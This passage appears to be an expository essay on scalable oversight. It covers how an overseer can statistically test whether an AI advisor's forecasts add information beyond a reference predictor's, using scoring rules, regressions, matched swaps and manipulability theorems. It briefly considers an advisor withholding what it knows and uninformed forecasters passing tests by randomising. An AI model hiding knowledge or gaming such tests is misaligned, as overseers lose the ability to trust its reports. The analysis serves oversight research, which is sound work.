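# Certifying that an AI advisor knows more than a reference predictor without ground truth

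## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Comparative forecast testing checks whether a forecaster knows something by comparing its probabilities, and those of a second forecaster, with what happens. Atmospheric scientists have long used this method. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes how they measure a forecast against a reference, typically one drawn from the historical record for that place and date.

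The same comparison can help a person (the overseer) who has to supervise an AI system (the advisor). The advisor gives the overseer probabilities on questions where the overseer's own judgement is little help. The overseer also has probabilities from a source they understand, the reference predictor, which might be a panel of people, a market price or a simple formula. A comparative test uses both sets of forecasts and the outcomes to determine which forecaster did better, though the result may be inconclusive.

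Research on scalable oversight asks how people or weaker systems can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. One approach is to question the advisor about its reasons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer with the judge in a "consultancy", an experimental set-up in which a single model argues for an answer and replies to a weaker judge's questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran consultancies with human judges and found that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a forecast comparison, the advisor does not argue for its answer. It commits to numbers in advance, and the overseer only has to be able to read the outcome.

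The question is pressing because the best AI forecasters now perform about as well as top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of ten AI systems by a margin well within chance. Human judgement is therefore becoming a weaker check on such advice, and an overseer who overrules the advisor on instinct may replace a better forecast with a worse one.

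### A thousand plants

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 industrial plants, and about 1% of them have a serious accident in any year. The reference predictor is a formula that assigns every plant a risk of 1%. The advisor, an AI system that has processed far more inspection records than the regulator could, assigns a risk of 1.8% to half the plants and 0.2% to the other half.

Both forecasters expect ten accidents a year in total, but they disagree about where the accidents will happen. A regulator with only enough inspectors for 500 plants wants to know whether the advisor is right, but cannot independently work out the risk at any one plant.

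### Two kinds of missing ground truth

"Without ground truth" can mean that nobody observes the true probability of an outcome, or that nobody observes the outcome itself.

True probabilities are never observed. A plant either has an accident this year or does not, and neither result reveals whether its risk was 1.8% or 1%. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about five-year survival after a cancer diagnosis, which no patient can repeat. It adds that outcomes alone cannot even establish whether any true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If ten of 1,000 plants had a cracked valve that was certain to fail and the other 990 were certain to be safe, the year's accident record could look the same as if every plant had a 1% risk.

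One solution is to read a probability as a frequency within a group, so that "1.8%" means that 18 in every thousand plants of this type have an accident. This works when the types are broad. But if the advisor uses hundreds of measurements, every plant becomes its own type, and there is no group in which to count accidents. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives a well-known example of the resulting confusion. Angelina Jolie spoke of an 87% risk of breast cancer as if it were specific to her, but the figure appears to come from a genetic testing company's website, where it is the top of the range for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

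A comparative test can work despite this gap. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) write out the difference between two forecasters' scores on a yes-or-no question. The difference takes one value if the event happens and another if it does not. Its expected value is therefore linear in the true probability, and over many questions the observed outcomes can replace the unobserved probabilities.

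Missing outcomes are a bigger problem, because nothing can substitute for them. Outcomes may be rare, like the regulator's ten accidents a year, or late, like those for a forecast of five-year survival, which takes five years to grade. Some never arrive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers whether a Democratic election win would hurt the American economy. If the Democrats lose, there is nothing to score. If they win and the economy does badly, an economy that was already bad may have won them the election, so the causal question is still open. Similarly, if the regulator closes a plant on the advisor's warning, nobody will learn whether that plant would have had an accident.

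### Scoring a probability

Where outcomes do arrive, the overseer needs a rule for turning a probability and an outcome into a grade. Write p for the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Both are penalties, so lower is better, as in Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Other papers flip the sign, and the Brier scores in Serafini and colleagues are also twice as large because they sum the errors on both "accident" and "no accident".

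A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is noise that no forecaster can remove. The second is the squared distance between the forecast p and the truth q, which is zero only when p = q.

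Some plausible rules lack this property. One is the unsquared distance between p and y. For a plant with a true risk of 1%, an honest forecast of 1% has an expected penalty of 0.0198, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.01, so a forecaster who declared all such plants perfectly safe would beat an honest one. A less obvious example is the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank earthquake forecasts. Serafini and colleagues found that it is improper in general and that the direction of its bias depends on which forecasts are compared.

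A proper scoring rule can also be too coarse to distinguish between forecasters. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, as proper but not strictly proper. It is useless to the regulator because both forecasters' forecasts are always below 50%, so their zero-one scores are always identical.

In a hypothetical example, the reference predictor assigns a probability of 50% to each of four events, and the advisor assigns them 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%. The first and third events happen.

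| Question | Advisor | Happened? | Advisor's Brier score | Reference's Brier score | Advisor's log score | Reference's log score | Advisor's probability for the result ÷ reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | no | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 1.8 |
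| All four | | | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.449 | 2.773 | 1.38 |

The bottom row gives the sum of the unrounded scores and the product of the ratios. The advisor's average Brier score is 0.225, only slightly better than the reference predictor's 0.25, because the advisor leaned the wrong way on two of the four questions.

A forecaster's score means little without a second forecaster's score on the same questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, Scott Alexander observes that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Similarly, the flat 1% forecast for the plants has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than the 0.25 in the table, even though the forecast contains no information about any particular plant.

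### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability p, a fraction p happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. The reference predictor in the table is perfectly calibrated because it gave a probability of 50% four times and two of the events happened. The flat 1% forecast for the plants is also calibrated in any year with ten accidents. The advisor gave each of its probabilities only once, so four questions are too few to tell whether it is calibrated.

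This is why Gneiting and Raftery also ask forecasts to be sharp, meaning that they concentrate their probability instead of spreading it. They note that forecasts built from the historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. A worse problem is that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass a calibration test no matter how events turn out. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) traces this problem to a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra.

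The likelihood ratio is the probability that the advisor gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability that the reference predictor gave to it. In the table it is 1.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.38, so the four results were 1.38 times as probable under the advisor's forecasts. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms,

ln(likelihood ratio) = reference's total log score − advisor's total log score

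In the table, the log scores differ by 2.773 − 2.449 = 0.324, which is also the natural logarithm of the unrounded likelihood ratio (about 1.38). So an overseer runs the same test whether they compare log scores or compute a likelihood ratio. Gneiting and Raftery credit this observation to I. J. Good, who in 1952 named the logarithm the "weight of evidence". They add that it holds for any forecasting rules that are fully specified before the outcomes come in.

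If questions resolve one after another, each forecast can take account of the earlier outcomes, so the product of the probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence. But the regulator's 1,000 forecasts all cover the same year, so multiplying them treats accidents at different plants as independent. That assumption fails if a flood or a shared bad component affects several plants.

### How small the advantage is

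Now suppose the advisor is exactly right about the plants. Given what we can learn from outcomes, this only has to mean that the accident rate is 1.8% in one half and 0.2% in the other. The advisor's forecasts then match the true rates, while the reference predictor's 1% is off by 0.008 at every plant. By the algebra above, the advisor's expected Brier score is better by 0.008², or 0.000064. The advisor scores 0.009836 and the reference predictor 0.0099, an improvement of only about two-thirds of 1%, even though the advisor has identified the half of the plants where nine in ten accidents will happen.

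Over 1,000 plants the expected lead in total Brier score is 0.064. The actual lead in a given year depends only on where the accidents fall. If H of them happen in the high-risk half and L in the low-risk half, it is

0.016 × (H − L) − 0.064

The expected split of nine and one gives the advisor its lead of 0.064. A split of seven and three gives an exact tie, and a split of six and four puts the reference predictor ahead. If accidents are independent, an advisor that knows the rates perfectly fails to beat the reference predictor in about one year in eight. Serafini and colleagues handle this sort of noise by computing a confidence interval for the score difference and expressing no preference when the data are insufficient to support one.

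The same year looks rather different under the log score. With nine accidents in the high-risk half and one in the low-risk half, the likelihood ratio is about 41 to 1 in the advisor's favour, which sounds like much more than two-thirds of 1%. With seven and three, the Brier scores tie, but the likelihood ratio is about 2 to 1 in favour of the reference predictor.

The reason is that the Brier score responds to absolute differences between forecasts and the log score to relative ones. An accident at a supposedly safe plant worsens the advisor's Brier score relative to the reference predictor's by about 0.016, and an accident at a supposedly dangerous plant improves it by almost exactly the same amount. The accident at the dangerous plant multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, but the one at the safe plant divides it by 5, because the advisor gave that accident a fifth of the probability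 that the reference predictor did. If an advisor forecasts 0% for a plant that then has an accident, its log penalty is infinite, while its Brier penalty for that plant is 1. Serafini and colleagues point out that when the true risk is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk.

The choice of scoring rule can therefore decide the verdict. Suppose eight accidents happen in the high-risk half and three in the low-risk half. The advisor wins on total Brier score, by 0.016, but loses on log score, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that all proper scoring rules rank an exactly correct forecaster best in the long run, but can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. If the true accident rates in the two halves were 1.6% and 0.6%, the two scores would still give different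 verdicts however many years the regulator waited. In that case, the advisor knows which half of the plants is more dangerous but overstates the difference.

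## What it means to know more than a reference predictor

Whether an advisor that picks the right half of the plants but exaggerates the difference "knows more" than the reference predictor depends on what the overseer means. There are at least three possible claims:

- Better expected score: on average, a proper scoring rule gives the advisor a lower penalty than the reference predictor.
- Added information: among questions to which the reference predictor assigns the same probability, the chance of the event still varies with the advisor's forecast.
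- Sufficiency: someone who had only the advisor's forecasts could use them to generate forecasts that perform exactly like the reference predictor's.

None of these implies either of the others.

### Three advisors

It helps to split the Brier score into two parts. Group the plants by the forecast p that they received, and let ρ be the actual accident rate in each group. Then

expected Brier score = average of (p − ρ)² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)

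The first part measures miscalibration. The second part, refinement, is low when the forecaster has sorted the plants into groups with very different accident rates. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) prove in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that every proper score splits in a similar way. Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that refinement, not calibration, is evidence of expertise.

Suppose the advisor again assigns 1.8% and 0.2% to the two halves, but the true rates are 1.2% and 0.8%. It correctly identifies the riskier half but overstates the gap fourfold. Its refinement is 0.009896, slightly better than the reference predictor's 0.0099, but miscalibration adds 0.000036. Its total is therefore 0.009932, which is worse than the reference predictor's. Its expected log score is also worse. The advisor still has added information, because the plants it flags have accidents one and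 a half times as often as the others, while the reference predictor treats all plants alike. If an overseer relabelled 1.8% as 1.2% and 0.2% as 0.8%, the resulting forecasts would beat the reference predictor's.

Now suppose that the true rate is 2% at every plant. The reference predictor still forecasts 1% for each plant and the advisor forecasts 2%. The advisor has the better expected Brier score, 0.0196 against 0.0197, but it cannot tell one plant from another. Its forecasts would help the regulator budget for twenty accidents instead of ten, but not decide where to send inspectors. (If the advisor had moved from 1% to 2% only in years when accidents doubled, that would be added information, but one year of identical forecasts cannot show it.) *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) guards against this problem by comparing language models with a constant forecast set at the observed frequency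 of the event. More generally, any fixed formula that corrects a bias in the reference predictor's forecasts will improve the score without adding information.

An advisor that copies the reference predictor gets the same score as the predictor on every question and adds nothing, however good the forecasts are. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) note in *On comparison of expert* that a comparative test must be inconclusive when the two forecasters always agree.

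The flat 2% forecast won only because the reference predictor was miscalibrated. If both forecasters are calibrated, their expected Brier scores differ only in refinement. The advisor can then get a better expected score only by using information that the reference predictor's forecasts lack, because its refinement can't be better without it.

### Sufficiency

The idea of sufficiency comes from David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing experiments, which DeGroot and Fienberg applied to weather forecasters. In Broecker's version (*Forecast sufficiency and scoring rules*, 2011), forecaster A is sufficient for forecaster B if some randomisation of A's forecasts produces forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's.

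For example, suppose the advisor correctly assigns accident rates of 1.8% and 0.2% to the two halves, and the reference predictor correctly assigns 1.4% to half the plants and 0.6% to the rest. The overseer can flip each of the advisor's labels with probability one quarter. The plants then labeled "high" have an accident rate of 0.75 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 0.2% = 1.4%, and the others have a rate of 0.6%. The reference predictor's forecasts are therefore no more useful than a noisy version of the advisor's.

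DeGroot and Fienberg show that when two forecasters are calibrated and one is sufficient for the other, the sufficient one does at least as well under every strictly proper scoring rule, so the choice of rule cannot reverse their ranking. However, many pairs of forecasters cannot be compared this way, because neither is sufficient for the other.

Even if the advisor's forecasts are sufficient for the reference predictor's, the overseer may still need both. Suppose the advisor sorts 1,000 plants by their inspection records and the reference predictor sorts them by the age of their equipment. Each correctly assigns an accident risk of 1.8% to the half it flags and 0.2% to the other half, but the halves they flag only partly overlap. Their forecasts have identical statistical properties, so each is sufficient for the other. The accident rates might be 3.24% at the 250 plants that both flag,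 0.36% at the 500 that only one flags, and 0.04% at the 250 that neither flags. The 250 plants that both flag would then have 81% of the accidents, and the overseer would need both forecasts to identify them.

DeGroot and Fienberg state the stronger condition that would justify discarding the reference predictor. Once the overseer knows the advisor's forecast, the chance of the event must no longer depend on the reference predictor's forecast. They call this being sufficient for the pair of forecasters. It implies ordinary sufficiency, but the reverse does not hold because ordinary sufficiency ignores how the two sets of forecasts relate to each other. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that one information source is more valuable than another, whatever else the user has access to, exactly when every reading of the better source either reveals the truth or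 refines the other source's reading.

Here "sufficient" has Blackwell's weaker meaning. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) uses the word for the stronger condition, which the table lists separately. The table's last row compares an advisor that also uses inspection records but sorts less well, into calibrated forecasts of 1.2% and 0.8%, with the reference predictor that uses age.

| Advisor | Better expected Brier score? | Added information? | Sufficient for the reference? | Reference adds nothing to it? |
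|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right halves, exaggerated gap | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct 2% for every plant | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Copy of the reference | tie | no | yes | yes |
| Equally good, different evidence | tie | yes | yes | no |
| Weaker, different evidence | no | yes | no | no |

Sufficiency means little in the first two rows because the reference predictor always gives the same forecast, which anyone can reproduce without knowing anything. It also means little for the copier. To show that the advisor knows *more*, an overseer therefore has to test for added information.

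### Testing for added information by regression

One way to do this is to regress past outcomes on both forecasts. The natural scale is log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns probabilities between 0 and 1 into numbers without upper or lower limits. With a for the advisor's forecast and r for the reference predictor's, the model is

log odds of the event = α + β_R × log odds(r) + β_A × log odds(a)

The overseer fits α, β_R and β_A to the data and tests whether β_A differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If the reference predictor is calibrated and the advisor adds nothing, the true values are α = 0, β_R = 1 and β_A = 0.

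This test does not penalize overconfidence. For the advisor that exaggerated the gap fourfold, β_A would approach about 0.19 with enough data, so the regression shrinks the advisor's forecasts but still detects the information in them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) runs a one-forecast version of this regression on prediction-market prices and interprets a slope below 1 as overconfidence and a slope above 1 as underconfidence, if α is close to zero. β_A is undetermined for the flat 2% forecast and the copier, because the regression cannot distinguish a constant forecast from α or a copy from the original.

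Economists call this an encompassing test. The reference predictor "encompasses" the advisor if the best combination of the two gives the advisor no weight. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compares three versions of the test, which combine probabilities instead of log odds. The first leaves both weights free, the second makes them add up to 1, and the third fixes the reference predictor's weight at 1. The paper shows that the second and third versions can give weight to a forecast that gets none in the first.

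Suppose that the *reference predictor* is the overconfident one, assigning 1.8% and 0.2% when the true rates are 1.2% and 0.8%, and that an ignorant advisor assigns 1% to every plant. If the weights have to add up to 1, the best mixture gives the advisor a weight of 75%, because mixing in a constant moves the exaggerated forecasts closer to the true rates. An overseer who relied on that weight would issue a false certificate. With free weights, the regression still cuts the reference predictor's weight to 25%, but α supplies the constant, so the advisor needs no weight.

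A regression can also show that a forecaster adds nothing to a reference predictor even when the two are almost equally accurate. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football with the betting market. Over 2,660 matches, the model picked the right result 53.4% of the time and the market 54.8%. A weighted combination of the two got the same score as the market alone, to four decimal places.

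The regression's main weakness is that it assumes a linear relationship on the log-odds scale. If the reference predictor's errors are nonlinear on that scale, an advisor that merely applies a suitable nonlinear transformation to the reference predictor's forecasts can have a nonzero β_A.

### Swapping forecasts between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, avoid that assumption. They tested people against an algorithm, the reverse of the overseer's problem. The people were emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and the algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score calculated from nine patient characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. Their procedure, ExpertTest, works as follows:

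1. Pair up patients who are identical, or nearly so, on all nine characteristics.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Calculate the loss for the shuffled data, for example the number of wrong decisions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, chance determines which of two identical patients got the better decision, and the real data should look like any of the shuffled versions. If swapping tends to raise the loss, the doctors must have been using something else. That might be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

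The data covered 3,617 patients. The doctors' decisions were correct for 55% of them, counting an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or was readmitted. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%, and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, against the doctors' 99%. The doctors were less accurate than the algorithm but still added information, which a hospital might have lost by automating the decision on the basis of accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have raised the loss in 42 pairs and lowered it in only 2.

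Alur and colleagues note that one can instead pair cases that received the same prediction from a particular algorithm. The overseer can therefore reverse the roles, matching plants on the reference predictor's forecast and swapping the advisor's. If the reference predictor forecasts 1% for every plant, all the plants match, so the regulator can pair each plant the advisor flagged with an unflagged one. Suppose ten accidents happen in ten different pairs, nine of them at the flagged plant. If the flags carried no information about accidents, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The overconfident advisor's expected split is six to four, and uninformative flags would do at least as well 38% of the time. Both advisors have added information, but one year of accidents would probably reveal it only for the first.

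Inexact matches are riskier for AI advisors than for doctors. The guarantee against false positives depends on the expert treating nearly identical cases in nearly the same way, and an AI that copies the reference predictor to the last decimal place breaks this assumption. If the overseer matches a plant at 1.0% with one at 1.2%, the copier gives the higher forecast to the plant that is riskier, so swapping the two forecasts raises the expected loss. With enough such pairs, the copier passes the test.

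Exact matches also become scarce when each case has many features. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) proposes a test for such cases that can handle complex inputs. For example, it can test whether the content of a language model's response helps predict the feedback it receives, after accounting for the response's length and other recorded characteristics. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the matching approach from forecasts to actions, testing whether college advisers' interventions predict students' outcomes in ways that administrative data cannot explain.

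### Which decision needs which claim

If the regulator must choose between replacing the reference predictor and keeping it, the relevant claim is that the advisor has a better expected score. The correct 2% forecast should replace the 1% forecast even though it doesn't help rank plants. The score must reflect how people will use the forecasts. Suppose an inspection is worth its cost only at plants with a risk above 1.5%. A regulator who takes the overconfident advisor's 1.8% at face value will inspect 500 plants with a true risk of 1.2%, and would have done better with the reference predictor. If the regulator already has the budget to inspect exactly 500 plants, the same advisor is more useful than the reference predictor, because its list covers six in ten accidents instead of five. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose measuring the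 largest advantage that one forecaster has over another across all decisions of a standard size, assuming that users take the forecasts at face value.

For *combining* the two forecasters, the relevant claim is that the advisor adds information, and its own score can be a poor guide to whether it does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information alone from its marginal value to someone who already has information, and proves that the ratio between them can take any value from zero upwards. In the earlier example of two equally good forecasters with different evidence, suppose that inspections are worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%. Neither forecaster ever goes above 1.8%, so neither would lead to any inspections on its own. Together they identify 250 plants with a risk of 3.24%. Similarly, *AIA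 Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining an AI system's forecasts with the market price improved on liquid prediction markets, even though the AI system alone scored worse than the markets. The weights in that combination had to add up to 1.

Sometimes the overseer can work out the combined forecast without observing any new outcomes. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally common types of case and two calibrated forecasters. One forecaster assigns 30% to the first two types and 70% to the third. The other assigns 10% to the first type and 60% to the other two. Since the first two types average 30% and the first type is at 10%, the second type must be at 50%, which neither forecaster reported.

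Even when an advisor adds information, some ways of combining the forecasts do not improve decisions. In the example with different evidence, each forecaster put the risk at 1.8 times the average, so the overseer could multiply 1.8 by 1.8 to reach 3.24%. If the advisor were a copier, the same calculation would give 3.24% when the true risk was 1.8%, and trigger 500 inspections that were not worth their cost. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and show that it can lead a person with AI advice to make worse decisions than they would have made alone, even when the advice is informative.

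*Deferring* to the advisor means acting on its forecast without consulting the reference predictor, even where the two would disagree. This requires the strong condition, that the reference predictor adds nothing to the advisor's forecast. The advisor must also be calibrated, or the overseer must know how to correct it. The overseer can use the same tests with the roles reversed, either checking whether β_R is zero or matching cases on the advisor's forecast and swapping the reference predictor's forecasts between them. But the case for deferring depends on finding no effect, and with ten accidents a year a test could easily miss a real effect. It is therefore much easier to show that deferring would waste information than to show that it would not.

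All of these claims concern the advisor's reported forecasts, so they set only a lower limit on what it knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure of added information on the premise that any information an agent uses will eventually show up as variation in its decisions. Information that the agent has but does not use, or chooses not to report, would not show up this way. An advisor that knew the true rates were 1.2% and 0.8%, but rounded its forecasts to the nearest whole per cent, would forecast 1% for every plant, and no test on those forecasts could distinguish it from a copier.

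## Why a forecaster tested alone can pass without knowledge

All of the tests so far compare the advisor with a reference predictor. It would be simpler to test the advisor alone by checking its forecasts against the outcomes, but a forecaster who knows nothing can pass such tests. Calibration, the obvious property to check, is one example. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, but a forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything.

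### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain for the next day, and can only answer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The tester allows an error of ten percentage points, so it should rain on 20% to 40% of the days with a 30% forecast, for example.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can fail this test badly. An opponent who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that it rained on every "30%" day and on no "70%" day. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that the forecaster can avoid this by randomising. If the opponent must choose the weather without seeing the latest random draw, the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

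The forecaster needs very little randomness. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999), it only ever randomises between two neighbouring forecasts. For example, suppose the forecaster has said 30% on 20 days, of which 9 were wet, and 50% on another 20 days, of which 7 were wet. Both groups are outside their permitted ranges, which meet at 40%. At 40%, each group would have 8 wet days, so the 30% group has one too many and the 50% group has one too few, for a total error of 2.

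The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 30% and 50%. The chosen group will have 21 days, and 40% of 21 is 8.4, so the total error becomes:

| Forecast chosen | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| 50% | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The expected error is still 2 whatever the weather does, but there are now more forecasts. If one group is further from the boundary than the other, the forecaster weights the coin towards the group with the smaller error. Over many days the total error still drifts by chance, but only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so the error per forecast shrinks towards zero. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this rate is the best possible in general.

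If some group is within its range or has no days in it yet, the forecaster uses that group's forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster can always find a suitable pair. The 10% group can't have too few wet days, because its range starts at zero, and the 90% group can't have too many. So, going up from 10% to 90%, some group with too many wet days must be followed by one with too few. The forecaster needs no meteorology for this, only a coin and a running tally for each of the five groups.

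The tester could look for patterns as well as overall frequencies. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. Always forecasting a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, even if the tester grades odd and even days separately, but it fails if the tester looks only at days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable list of such checks, even a list of every check that a computer program could carry out.

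### The general impossibility result

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends far beyond calibration. His theorem concerns laws, where a law assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes and therefore implies a forecast after every history. It has three premises:

- The test ends in finite time, after a number of outcomes fixed in advance.
- The test rarely rejects the truth. Whatever the true law is, a forecaster who announces it passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε might be 5%.
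- Any law is allowed, so the tester rules out nothing in advance about how the outcomes arise.

If all three hold, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the outcomes has a random strategy that passes with probability about 1 − ε on every sequence. Sandroni's version covered tests that use only the forecasts made along the observed sequence. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests that can examine the whole announced law.

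A single yes-or-no question shows why the second premise is so restrictive. Suppose the forecaster says 50%. If the tester failed this forecast when the event happened, or when it didn't, the tester would reject a correct 50% forecast at least half the time. So the tester has to pass it either way. With many questions, the tester can fail each law on a few sequences that the law makes very unlikely. No single announcement is then guaranteed to be safe, but the forecaster can still be safe by choosing an announcement at random.

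The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the true law P. The forecaster announces a law, possibly drawn from a lottery ζ over laws. Let V(P, ζ) be the probability that the forecaster passes. For every P, a forecaster who knows P can announce it and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. To pass without knowing P, the forecaster needs a single lottery that works against every P.

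In many games, having a good reply to every move does not mean having a strategy that works against every move. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a reply that beats it, but no strategy reliably beats all three, because an opponent who picks at random leaves no winning reply. In the forecasting game, picking at random doesn't help the opponent. If the opponent tosses a coin to choose between two laws, the outcomes follow the average of the two, which is itself a law. The forecaster could announce that average and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. There is therefore a good reply even to every random choice, and this is what allows the minimax theorem to reverse the order of the two choices:

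max over ζ of [min over P of V(P, ζ)] = min over P of [max over ζ of V(P, ζ)] ≥ 1 − ε

A single lottery therefore passes with probability 1 − ε, minus an arbitrarily small loss, against every law. These laws include those that put all their probability on one sequence, so the lottery also passes with that probability on every individual sequence.

The argument uses all three premises. Because the horizon is finite, a small change in the law makes only a small change in V, which the minimax theorem requires. The limit on rejecting the truth ensures that the forecaster has a good reply to each law. Because any law is allowed, the average of two allowed laws is also allowed.

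Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, consider a tester who pays a fee for a forecast and charges a penalty if the forecast fails the test. Suppose the fee is 10, the penalty is 100, and an informed forecaster fails with probability at most ε = 5%. The informed forecaster then expects to earn at least 10 − 5 = 5. An uninformed forecaster who picks a forecast at random using the right lottery expects almost as much, whatever the outcomes, so the offer attracts both.

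Keeping the test secret does not help much. Foster and Vohra point out that a random mixture of good tests is also a good test, so a forecaster who knows the odds of facing each test can prepare for the mixture.

Replacing calibration with a proper scoring rule does not fix the problem, because the tester cannot know where to set the pass mark. A forecaster who always says 50% gets the same log score whether the events are perfectly predictable or like fair coin tosses, where nobody could do better. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are therefore cannot tell whether that score is the best possible. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one against an unknown law.

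### Can the tester relax the premises?

Allowing the test to reject the truth more often does not by itself help it distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. If a test guarantees informed forecasters only a 60% chance of passing, then by the same theorem an uninformed forecaster can pass with a chance of almost 60%. The tester can do better by restricting the permitted set of laws, and Pomatto identifies which restrictions work, but choosing one requires prior knowledge about the outcomes.

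Dropping the time limit helps only if the tester also has access to forecasts about histories that did not occur. An example would be the probability that the advisor would have given for rain on Friday if Thursday had been dry, when Thursday was in fact wet. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, summarise Eran Shmaya's proof that without such forecasts an uninformed forecaster can pass even a test that uses infinitely many outcomes. (There are exceptions, but they are exotic tests whose construction depends on the axiom of choice.) The possibilities when any law is allowed and the test rarely rejects the truth are:

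| | Tester uses only forecasts actually made | Tester also uses forecasts for other histories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of outcomes | uninformed forecaster can pass | uninformed forecaster can pass |
| Unlimited outcomes | uninformed forecaster can pass | some tests cannot be manipulated |

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found the first nonmanipulable test in 2006. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. As a result, if a forecaster predicted fair coin tosses and the outcomes followed a simple repeating pattern, no researcher could determine whether the test rejected the forecaster.

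Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without this defect. The tester first lists some simple sequences, such as all those in which it eventually stops raining for good. For each one, the tester uses the announced law to calculate how long the outcomes would have to follow the sequence for that to be very improbable. The law fails if, however strictly the tester defines "very improbable", the actual outcomes follow some listed sequence for that long. The calculation needs the forecasts that the advisor would have made if the outcomes had kept following the listed sequence.

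Such tests demand a lot from the tester:

- The tester has to obtain a complete law before seeing any outcomes. For only 30 yes-or-no questions asked in sequence, this means 2³⁰ − 1 forecasts, or more than a billion.
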